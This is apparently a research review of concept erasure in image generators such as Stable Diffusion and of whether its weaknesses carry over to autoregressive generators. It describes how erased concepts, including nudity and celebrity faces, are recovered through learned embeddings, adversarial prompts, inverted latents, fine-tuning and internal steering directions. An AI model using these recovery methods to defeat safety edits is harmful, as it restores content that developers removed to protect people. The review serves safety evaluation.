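# Whether concept-erasure findings from open diffusion models apply to autoregressive multimodal image generators

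## How diffusion and autoregressive models make images, and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image generator is a neural network, or a chain of several, that turns a written description into a picture. Companies and research groups train these generators on very large collections of captioned images, and the generators learn to produce some things that people object to, such as a living painter's style, a particular person's face or explicit material. Concept erasure means changing a trained generator so that it no longer produces one chosen object, style, person or kind of content. A generator changed in this way is called an erased model.

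The two obvious alternatives to concept erasure are retraining on filtered data and adding safeguards outside the network, and neither is very attractive. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open generator. Filtering also removed only part of the unwanted content. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. External safeguards, such as refusals, prompt filters and output filters, work only while the user cannot remove them, and anyone who downloaded the first Stable Diffusion could switch its filter off.

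Researchers began to erase concepts by editing model weights, mostly those of Stable Diffusion, and often found that they could bring the erased concept back. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Many newer systems are autoregressive generators, which predict an image as a sequence of parts, each conditioned on the parts already produced, much as a language model writes a sentence. To judge whether a finding about what erasure leaves behind depends on the architecture, we need to know where a concept enters each kind of model and which part an erasure method changes. We use Vincent van Gogh's style as the example throughout because it is harmless and very common in erasure papers.

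### Stable Diffusion, from prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three subnetworks. The first is the text encoder, which is separate from the image generator. It turns a prompt such as "a village at night in the style of Van Gogh" into a list of vectors for the generator, one for each word or piece of a word. The text encoder usually comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions.

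The picture itself takes shape in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work on which Stable Diffusion rests, first trained an autoencoder: an encoder that shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that restores it. The second subnetwork, a denoising network of a type called a U-Net, works only on such grids. In training it receives the latent of a real image with known noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, together with the text vectors $c$ and the step number $t$, and has to predict the noise:

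$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big\|^2$$

To generate a picture, the system starts with a grid of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the grid, the system subtracts some of the predicted noise, and the process repeats, often for about 50 steps.

The prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention, a kind of layer that occurs throughout the U-Net. Each location in the half-formed picture yields a query vector, and each text vector yields a key and a value, through three learned matrices:

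$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c, \quad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of the picture and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights. A patch of sky whose query matches the key for "Van Gogh" therefore takes in the value for "Van Gogh", which later layers turn into swirling brushwork. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ act only on text vectors, which makes them a natural place to intervene.

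The model also stores what things look like outside its cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, in which parts of the picture attend to one another, contributed car features in both cases. If Van Gogh's style works the same way, cutting the link from his name leaves in place much of what the model uses to produce the style.

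One more ingredient matters for erasure. At every step the system runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

This is classifier-free guidance, and the term in brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction. After the last step, the image decoder (the third subnetwork) turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

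### Generators that predict tokens

A token-by-token generator needs a way to write an image as a sequence of symbols. LlamaGen, the open system that Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, built on the architecture of the language model Llama, shows the standard recipe. An encoder compresses the image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of 16,384. The number of that entry is a visual token. At LlamaGen's default compression an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 16 by 16, or 256, tokens, and one of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024. A transformer then predicts the tokens row by row, from the top left:

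$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, c)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th visual token, $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $c$ is the text. At each position the transformer gives every codebook entry a score, called a logit, and the system draws one entry according to those scores and appends it. A diffusion model revises the whole grid at every step. Here a token stays as drawn, and everything after it has to fit. When the grid is full, an image decoder converts it to pixels.

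Designs differ in how they process the text. LlamaGen still has a separate text encoder, FLAN-T5 XL, which comes from a language model rather than from CLIP. A small network adapts the encoder's vectors, which then go before the visual tokens in the sequence. LlamaGen therefore has no cross-attention, and the visual tokens attend to the text through the same layers they use to attend to each other.

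Liquid has no separate text encoder. *Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added 8,192 visual tokens to the 256,000-token text vocabulary of Google's language model Gemma, and changed nothing else in its structure except to add the matching embeddings and outputs. "Van Gogh" in an image prompt therefore passes through the same layers as a written question about his life. Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also runs text and images through one transformer, but it merges them less fully. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one image encoder for understanding pictures and another for generating them, plus a separate output head for visual tokens.

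Erasure could be harder to confine when a model uses the same parts to understand and generate images. Wu and colleagues added 10 million image-understanding examples to a training mix of 30 million examples, and image generation improved. The FID, an error measure for which lower is better, fell from 19.9 to 14.9. Extra generation data also improved understanding. Because the comparison added data without removing any, part of the gain may reflect longer training. But if recognising a Van Gogh and painting one do use the same parts of the model, an edit that removes the ability to paint one may damage the ability to recognise one, and any recognition that remains may help restore the ability to paint. This problem hardly arises in Stable Diffusion, because its U-Net only generates images.

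A coarse-to-fine generator is also autoregressive, but its unit is a whole map of tokens. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced the scheme under the name next-scale prediction, or VAR. The first map, as *CSD-VAR* (2025) describes the process, consists of a single token. The transformer then predicts a slightly larger map, all of its tokens at once, then a larger one again, each conditioned on all the coarser maps:

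$$p(r_1, \dots, r_K \mid c) = \prod_k p(r_k \mid r_{<k},\, c)$$

The system enlarges all the maps to the final size, adds them up and passes the sum to a decoder. In the text-to-image version that *FasterVAR* (2025) analyses, the first map comes from the text embeddings, so the prompt influences the image from the start. However, a concept may become recognisable late in the process, because later scales add the local evidence that identifies it, such as facial details, according to *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026). For Van Gogh, that evidence would presumably be the brushstrokes, with the layout of the village settled several maps earlier. The scheme resembles diffusion in refining a whole image over several rounds, and it resembles language models in using discrete tokens and keeping each map fixed once the transformer has produced it.

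In a hybrid generator, an autoregressive transformer produces a representation of the image and a diffusion component renders it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this design in the open model BLIP3-o, partly because of hypotheses that OpenAI's GPT-4o works this way. From the prompt, the transformer produces a short series of visual features, which are continuous vectors rather than codebook entries. A diffusion transformer conditioned on those features generates a CLIP-style representation of the image, and a second diffusion stage turns that into pixels. In the recipe that worked best, the team first trained the transformer to understand images, then froze it while training the diffusion component to generate them. What the system has learned about painting in Van Gogh's style must therefore sit mainly in the diffusion component, while the transformer supplies the instruction to use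 it. Erasing the style from the transformer alone would remove only that instruction.

### Two ways to erase Van Gogh

*Not All Steps Matter* (2026) sorts erasure methods into three families: those that fine-tune the weights, those that compute new weights directly from a formula, and those that steer sampling without changing the weights. The third family falls outside the definition of erasure used here. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) classifies methods by the component they alter, chiefly the whole U-Net, its cross-attention layers or the CLIP text encoder. Two methods from 2023 show how the weight-changing families work, and both are still used as baselines, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

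Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues. They begin with probabilities. Write $\theta^*$ for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $c$ for the concept. The new model should make an image less likely the more strongly the original model would associate it with Van Gogh:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

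The number $\eta$ sets the strength. A diffusion model does not output probabilities, but its noise prediction corresponds, up to scaling, to the gradient of a log-probability. Taking logarithms and gradients, and using Bayes' rule to rewrite $P(c \mid x)$, one arrives at a target that the network can learn:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

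The term in brackets also appears in classifier-free guidance and is the change that the words "Van Gogh" make to the prediction. ESD subtracts a multiple of this change, where guidance would add it. At $\eta = 1$, the erased model given the name should move exactly as far away from the style as the original would move towards it.

In each training step, the model being trained produces a partly denoised picture from the prompt "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original model processes that picture twice, with the name and without it, and the two outputs are used to compute the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss as the squared distance between this target and the prediction of the model being trained. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these updates with one picture each. They needed no paintings because the targets came from the original model, which could already imitate Van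 Gogh's style.

The ESD-x variant retrains only the cross-attention layers. It suppressed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles nearly unchanged. The ESD-u variant retrains the remaining layers of the U-Net, and it also removed traces of his style from those of other artists. The paper recommends ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for concepts that should disappear whether or not the prompt mentions them. In both variants, however, the loss covers the network's behaviour only when it is conditioned on the text vectors for the erased name, so it doesn't constrain how the network responds to other input vectors that might produce the same brushwork.

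Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, needs no training loop. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers. Let $W_0$ be one of the old matrices, $c$ the text vector for "Van Gogh", $c_*$ the vector for a bland substitute such as "art", and $c_j$ the vectors for a set $P$ of concepts to keep, for example other painters. The new matrix should treat "Van Gogh" as the old one treated "art", and should treat everything in $P$ as before:

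$$\min_W \; \|W c - W_0 c_*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W_0 c_j\|^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so the answer comes in closed form:

$$W = \Big(W_0 c_* c^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} W_0 c_j c_j^\top\Big)\,M^{-1}, \qquad M = c\,c^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^\top$$

The inverse must exist, so restatements such as the one in *Empty SPACE* (2026) include a regularisation term that guarantees it. Summing over several concepts erases them all at once. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

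A little algebra shows how narrow the edit is. For a single erased vector the solution equals

$$W = W_0 + W_0\,(c_* - c)\;c^\top M^{-1}$$

so the new matrix is the old one plus a correction of rank one. An incoming text vector $u$ gets a push from "Van Gogh" towards "art", and the size of the push depends on one number, $c^\top M^{-1} u$. Every vector for which this number is zero passes through exactly as it did before the edit. Text vectors have several hundred dimensions and the condition removes just one of them, which leaves a lot of room. The algebra cannot settle whether some vector in that room still makes Stable Diffusion paint like Van Gogh. It does show that nothing in the edit rules it out, and UCE does not touch the layers that do the painting.

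ESD looks transferable to autoregressive generators, at least in theory. LlamaGen also uses guidance, but applies it to logits instead of noise predictions: the guided logit is $\ell_u + s(\ell_c - \ell_u)$, where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_u$ are the logits with and without the prompt and $s$ is the strength. Reversing the sign of the guidance term gives an ESD-style target for visual tokens. UCE depends more on the architecture. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, while the related method MACE can't be used on autoregressive models because it relies on a diffusion model's denoising schedule. But a generator that puts the text at the front of the sequence, as LlamaGen and Liquid do, has no projections reserved for text. Its key and value matrices also process visual tokens, so an edit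 meant for two words could alter how every part of the picture attends to every other part.

### Hidden or gone

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later experiments contradicted this claim. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) provides useful terms for describing what went wrong. It distinguishes avoidance, in which the edit steers the model away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, in which the edit removes the ability to draw it.

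The usual check is to prompt the erased model for a Van Gogh and conclude that the style is gone if the model returns a pleasant picture in another style. This cannot show whether erasure destroyed the concept or only made the model avoid it. Lu and colleagues point out that diffusion models also return a pleasant picture for a meaningless string of letters, so a coherent substitute is weak evidence about what remains inside the model. Some of the methods they examined resembled destruction in one experiment and avoidance in another, so it is probably better to treat the two as ends of a scale.

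A recovery test checks whether an erased model can still produce the concept by some route other than its usual name. One route is a learned embedding, an input vector that need not match any ordinary word and is optimised to represent the concept while the model's weights stay frozen. If such a vector makes the erased model produce images in Van Gogh's style, the ability to do so has survived. However, a vector fitted to his paintings carries some information about them, so a sceptic can say that the test partly supplies what it claims to find. Other routes start from visual context, such as giving the model *Starry Night* with a portion masked out and seeing how it fills the gap.

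A researcher with access to a model's internals can also look for a residual direction, which is a direction in the model's vector space that still represents the concept after erasure. Suppose the internal vectors for "a village in the style of Van Gogh" still differ from those for "a village" in the same consistent way as before the edit. The network then still distinguishes the style, even if none of its images show it. This does not prove that the model can generate the style, because the distinction may survive in early layers without later layers using it. A residual direction is therefore stronger evidence when a recovery test also brings the concept back.

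Erasure is mostly measured by the detection rate, the share of generated images in which an automatic classifier finds the concept. Lu and colleagues tested ten objects and three art styles, including Van Gogh's, using a standard object classifier for the objects and a style classifier for the art. After erasure, the detection rate for ordinary prompts should be close to zero. The recovery rate is the same measure applied to images from a recovery test. Both rates need to be compared with the unedited model's, because classifiers miss things. On images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, they found the concept only about 78 percent of the time. Compared with that 78 percent, a recovery rate of 60 percent means that most of the concept has come back.

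The CLIP score uses the CLIP model to measure how well an image matches a piece of text. It should be low for the erased concept and high for everything else. Scores fall in a narrow range, so a gap of a few points is large. Across the seven methods in Lu and colleagues' main comparison, erased concepts scored between about 20 and 24, and unrelated concepts between about 29 and 31.

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Researchers use it to check that an edit has not damaged the generator in general. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists at once, the damage was modest. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1, and the FID rose from 14.5 to 15.1. At 500 artists, the CLIP score fell to 21.1 and the FID rose to 72.4.

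Scores averaged over everyday captions do not reveal the loss of concepts close to the erased one. A model that had lost Edvard Munch's style along with Van Gogh's would score almost the same on pictures of buses and sandwiches. Lu and colleagues leave open whether an ideal erasure of Van Gogh's style should also remove some of Munch's.

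## Recovery tests on erased Stable Diffusion models

Doubts about concept erasure go back to 2023, the year ESD and UCE appeared. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven methods, which to their knowledge were all that existed for Stable Diffusion by that September. Five of them change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion only steer sampling, so this report doesn't count them as concept erasure. The team applied each method to ten objects, several art styles, the faces of two film stars and nudity. Prompts that named the concept then produced much less of it, but the team could usually use a few example images to learn an embedding that brought it back.

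A standard classifier recognised the objects in 77.9 percent of the unedited model's images. On average over the seven methods, erasure cut that to 9.9 percent, and the learned embeddings raised it to 57.9. The five methods that change weights suppressed the objects further, to an average of about 3.5 percent, but the embeddings raised that to 50. For the film stars' faces, the embeddings raised recognition from 8.2 percent to 67.1, compared with 90.9 for the unedited model.

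For styles, fifty people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that an image shared the style of real works by the artist. Images from ordinary prompts averaged 1.31. Images from learned embeddings averaged 3.7, which was higher than the score for images from the unedited model. This is a little suspicious, because a test of what remains after erasure shouldn't produce higher scores than the original model. The embedding probably picked up something from the example pictures that the artist's name alone did not convey.

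The paper concludes that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", but its table does not fully support this. Under Forget-Me-Not, parachutes rose from 2.0 to 93.4 percent, but churches and English springer spaniels stayed at zero. Under Selective Amnesia, the chain saw recovered only to 2.0 percent. Still, the averages are hard to reconcile with the idea that these methods remove concepts from the weights.

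Pham and colleagues interpreted erasure as a kind of input filter that diverts the erased name and prompts close to it, while other inputs still reach the concept. They supported this view with a transfer experiment, in which embeddings found on models with Van Gogh's style erased also made the unedited Stable Diffusion generate images in his style. The embeddings therefore seem to represent much the same thing in the edited and unedited models.

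For UCE, the algebra roughly predicts this, since many text vectors have the same effect after the edit as before it. It is less obvious why methods that retrain much of the U-Net should also behave like filters, and Pham and colleagues did not answer that question. Part of the reason may be that these methods, like ESD, mostly train the network's response to the erased name.

### Adversarial prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents

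Several later methods use adversarial training during erasure. They search for inputs that bring the concept back and train the model against them. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these methods, Receler, with ESD and UCE on ten everyday classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. An object detector found the right object in 96.1 percent of the unedited model's images. The table shows the percentage of images in which it found the object after erasure.

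| Route to the erased object | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, found on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, found on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent from the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

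Adversarial prompts are text that an algorithm has optimised to bring the erased concept back. Receler resists them completely, but its recovery rate nearly quadruples with learned embeddings. According to the paper's summary, recovery exceeds 90 percent with both learned embeddings and inverted latents when the tester has the model's weights, but for learned embeddings this is true only of ESD and UCE.

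Recovery also depends heavily on access to the erased model. An embedding found on the unedited model works much less well when transferred to the erased one, although small random changes to the example images raised the success rates to 74.0 percent for ESD and 54.2 percent for UCE.

The high figures for inverted latents are weaker evidence than they look. An inverted latent is the starting noise that leads to a given picture. Researchers find it by running the denoising steps in reverse from a picture of, say, an airplane. If the same network then runs forwards with an empty prompt, the forward steps nearly undo the backward ones and the airplane returns. This should happen to some extent even in a network that has never seen an airplane, because the noise holds the information about the picture. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such a latent preserves information about the concept.

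The results for UCE fit this explanation. UCE changes only how the network handles text, and an empty prompt contains hardly any text, so the erased model should behave almost like the original. UCE's rate is about 95 percent whether the original or the erased model produced the latent.

Their own defence, IRECE, gives a rough idea of how much the latent contributes. It finds the part of the half-finished picture that matches the concept and overwrites it with noise, so the erased model has to redraw that part. With latents from the erased models, the rate fell from 92.9 percent to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler. Much of the concept had therefore come from the latent. The erased model may have generated the rest based on the surrounding image, or the overwriting may have missed pieces of the airplane.

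*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between text and embedding attacks, in a comparison that covers only nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Against AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training and modifies the text encoder, two kinds of adversarial prompt brought the concept back in 3.40 and 0.00 percent of attempts. The learned embeddings of Pham and colleagues did so in 66.31 percent. On the unedited model, all three attacks succeeded in between 90 and 95 percent of attempts.

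So a method can block almost all prompt attacks and still fail two times in three against learned embeddings. STEREO, which also uses adversarial training, did well on all three tests. The two prompt attacks succeeded in 4.21 and 2.10 percent of attempts, and learned embeddings succeeded in 4.21 percent. BARRIER, the paper's own method, has the opposite weakness to AdvUnlearn. Learned embeddings succeeded against it in only 13.68 percent of attempts, but one of the prompt attacks succeeded in 37.89 percent. The tests covered a single concept, so they can't show how general these rankings are, although Receler's results on everyday objects repeat AdvUnlearn's pattern.

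### Four kinds of probe

Lu and colleagues ran several different tests on the same erased models to try to distinguish models that avoid a concept from models that have lost it. They tested UCE, STEREO, the two variants of ESD, and three more methods. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit against embeddings that bring the concept back. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to generate the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

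The table gives the preprint's recovery rates, in percent, over thirteen objects and styles. The unedited model's rate is about 78%. As a check for side effects, the bottom row shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts, so higher is better there.

| | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | ESD-u | STEREO | Task Vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
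| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Completing a picture after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Completing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise during sampling | 21.9 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
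| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 52.2 |

The first kind of probe uses learned embeddings or adversarial prompts to search for an input that brings back the erased concept. Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO resist these probes well, while UCE and ESD-x do badly. RECE, AdvUnlearn and Receler look strong against adversarial prompts but weak against learned embeddings.

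The second kind of test supplies visual context. In one version, the unedited model carries out the first few denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. Five steps out of fifty leave a very rough sketch, yet a model erased with UCE turned it into the erased concept 42.7 percent of the time. With STEREO, the rate was 3.2 percent after five steps and 21.2 percent after ten. With gradient ascent, it was only 3.2 percent after ten steps.

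In the other version, the erased model fills in a missing part of a picture of the concept. The classifier is of little use here because it scores the whole picture, including the part that was never removed, and every method scored between 62 and 69 percent. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative, and they put Task Vector (25.9) close to UCE (26.9). The Task Vector model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although learned embeddings had recovered almost nothing from it. But ESD-u scored 23.9, lower than gradient ascent at 24.8, which does not fit a neat division between methods that make a model avoid a concept and methods that destroy it.

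The third kind of probe adds random noise between the denoising steps so that sampling reaches regions it would normally miss. It needs no example image or optimised input. It brought the concept back in 20 to 30 percent of cases for UCE and both variants of ESD. Some of the apparent erasure depended on the sampler, because the usual deterministic sampler produced the concept in close to zero percent of cases, while a standard random sampler with no extra noise produced it in 13.0 percent for ESD-u, 16.9 percent for UCE and 20.4 percent for ESD-x.

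The noise probe has an advantage, however, because Lu and colleagues ran it several times and kept the image closest to the concept. They also sketch a proof that recovery has a positive probability when noise is added. The proof assumes that some trace of the concept survives, so it isn't evidence that one does.

The fourth kind of test tracks the concept as erasure proceeds. Lu and colleagues generated images at increasing edit strengths and measured how far they moved from the original concept in CLIP's vector space. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away and tended to settle on one consistent substitute. A destroyed concept might well behave like this, since the prompt still steers the model towards the same place and the model generates the closest thing it still can. Under ESD, the images became varied, much like those the model produces without a prompt,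 as though the prompt had stopped steering it. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so this evidence is only suggestive.

They class UCE and both forms of ESD as avoidance. Gradient ascent comes closest to destruction, with low rates on every probe except hole-filling, where the score is uninformative. It isn't a clean case of destruction, though, because the noise probe recovered a church from it where the searches for an input had failed. Task Vector and STEREO resemble destruction on some probes and avoidance on others.

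The more resistant methods also did more damage to unrelated concepts. Under gradient ascent and STEREO, the classifier recognised these concepts only about 52 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent under UCE. Broad quality scores can fail to reflect this kind of damage. In the comparison by Miksa and colleagues, which concerned a different concept, STEREO's CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.23, only about a point below the unedited model's.

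### Brief retraining

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects and five art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then tried to recover them by fine-tuning the erased models' weights for a few hundred updates. In their timing test on one object, this took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. They fine-tuned either with DreamBooth, a common tool for teaching a generator a new subject from a few photographs, or by reversing ESD's training objective so that it strengthened the concept.

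With ESD, recognition of the ten objects fell from 74.9 percent to 0.5, and the reversed objective brought it back to 76.7. DreamBooth brought it to 47.0. With UCE, where 11.2 percent had survived the erasure, the reversed objective reached 48.8 percent and DreamBooth 58.3. (The paper's text gives 59.03 percent in place of 48.8, but the rows of its table average to the lower figure.)

Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE leave the underlying representations largely intact. Their results don't establish that, because both recovery approaches may put the concept back. DreamBooth certainly adds something. On a CLIP-based measure of Caravaggio's style, the unedited model scored 0.226, the ESD model 0.099, and the ESD model after DreamBooth 0.971. The last score is about four times the unedited model's, so it can't be a measure of what survived erasure.

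DreamBooth fine-tuning can also make a model worse at generating the concept. UCE only partly suppressed golf balls, which the classifier recognised 93.3 percent of the time before erasure and 68.5 percent after it. After DreamBooth, the rate fell to 15.0 percent. A low rate after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that erasure removed the concept, just as a high rate doesn't prove that the concept survived erasure.

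The reversed objective has a different problem. In the paper's formula, the training target seems to come from the original, unerased model, though a later passage refers to signals within the erased models. If the target does come from the original, the procedure copies the concept from a model that has it into one that may not. The result would then provide little evidence about whether erasure had destroyed the concept, though it would still matter in practice, since anyone who can download an erased model can probably download the original as well.

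### Adding a direction inside the network

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, left the weights and the prompts alone and intervened in the network's internal vectors. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. With pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "cat" and "dog", they looked for features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond less after erasure. From about thirty of these features they built one fixed direction $v$, with the original model's values, and added it to the internal vector $h$ of the erased model at every step:

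$$h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

The strength $\alpha$ comes from a separate set of scenes. Since $v$ is the same for every prompt and random seed, it can't simply store a particular picture.

The main experiment tested six erasure methods on thirteen concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not. A combination counted as recovered if the direction brought the concept back more often than a random direction did, and the difference was both statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. When Shi and colleagues took the better of two rules for choosing layers, 40 of the 67 combinations were recovered: 26 of 28 for objects and nudity, but only 5 of 19 for styles and 9 of 20 for copyrighted characters and logos. When UCE had erased cats, the direction brought them back in 76 percent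 of the test images and the random direction in none.

Their controls are good evidence that the choice of features mattered, not just the size of the push. With one of the two layer rules, the chosen features had a mean success rate of 40 percent, compared with 2 percent for random features and 4 percent for features of a different concept, all with the same size of push. Features whose response had persisted after erasure rarely did better than the weakened ones. They also reran the noise probe of Lu and colleagues with only one image per prompt. It found the concept 4 percent of the time, so keeping the best of several images may account for much of its earlier success.

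The low figures for styles don't show that the styles are gone, because a simpler direction recovered some that the sparse features missed. This direction, the average difference between the original model's vectors with and without the concept, scored 37 percent on styles, against 24 percent for the sparse features. It also brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet, on which the sparse features had failed.

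Some of the successes are doubtful as well. The detectors sometimes responded to cat fur without a cat, or to repeated bicycle frames that had crowded out the person in the prompt. Seurat was the only painter whose style came back regularly, and a check of two of those cases suggested that the detector's result depended on whether "pointillism" was among the competing labels.

Shi and colleagues call the main experiment exploratory because they had seen some test results before they settled the method. Their later tests, with the procedure fixed in advance, gave much weaker results. For cats erased by UCE, 7 of 48 images passed the detector, against none for random features. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but it would have missed their 20-point threshold. In a sample from the same combination, human judges found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, against 1 of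 20 for the random control. On FLUX.1-schnell, a newer diffusion model, there was little difference for English springer spaniels, with 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

The direction also contains information about the concept. Shi and colleagues found that it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and they acknowledge that the erased model may be building the object from that information. Their controls with random and wrong-concept directions show that the direction's content matters, but can't show whether the erased model still had that content itself.

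### Could the tests teach the concept afresh?

Recovering a concept shows that it was never removed only if the same test would fail on a model that lacked the concept, and it isn't obvious that it would. Suppose a generator was trained on no images of churches but on plenty of stone walls, towers and arched windows. A vector fitted to photographs of churches might combine these into something that a classifier accepts as a church. Fine-tuning is an even clearer case, since people use DreamBooth to teach a generator things that weren't in its training data, such as their own dog. Liu and Zhang nevertheless define a concept as "not genuinely removed" if small changes to the weights and the prompt can bring it back. By that definition, the generator trained without churches would count as having retained them if small changes were enough to teach it the concept.

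The recovery routes differ in how much information about the erased concept they can supply. Added noise supplies none, apart from any selection of the best image. An adversarial prompt is a short string of tokens that the model already knows. A learned embedding has a few hundred numbers or so, which is enough to select and combine things the model can draw, but hardly enough to describe brushwork from scratch. Fine-tuning can change large parts of the network, and an inverted latent contains most of an image. Recovery rates rise in roughly the same order, from 20 or 30 percent for noise on the weaker erasure methods to over 90 percent for inverted latents. The studies use different concepts and detectors, so the comparison is loose. Still, we would expect this pattern if the tests supplied part of what they recover, which is a good reason not to treat the highest rates as the most informative.

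To address this problem, Pham and colleagues ran two controls using models with little or no training on the concept. The first compared concepts that are common in Stable Diffusion's training data with others that are probably absent from it. For the second, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of one model's training data. In both experiments, learned embeddings worked much worse for the unfamiliar concept. This is the right kind of control, and it counts against the strong version of the objection, that a learned embedding can make a model generate anything.

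This result doesn't rule out the weaker version. "Much worse" still allows for some contribution from the embedding, and a model of handwritten digits has few neighbouring concepts to build from. Pham and colleagues also found that erased models could place a recovered concept in new scenes about as well as the original model could. So the embeddings had not merely stored the example pictures, though a newly taught concept might also pass this test.

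The differences between erasure methods serve as a second, unplanned control. Lu and colleagues tested all seven erased models with the same kind of learned embeddings. If the embeddings had introduced the concept afresh, they should have done so in every model, yet the recovery rate was 71.2 percent under UCE and 0.6 percent under gradient ascent. Two objections seem fair. Gradient ascent had damaged the model generally, which may have left it less able to learn. STEREO trains against inputs of this sort, so it could block them while leaving the concept in place. Its rise to 21.2 percent in the picture-completion test suggests as much. These objections make the low rates harder to interpret, but they don't explain why UCE's rate is so high.

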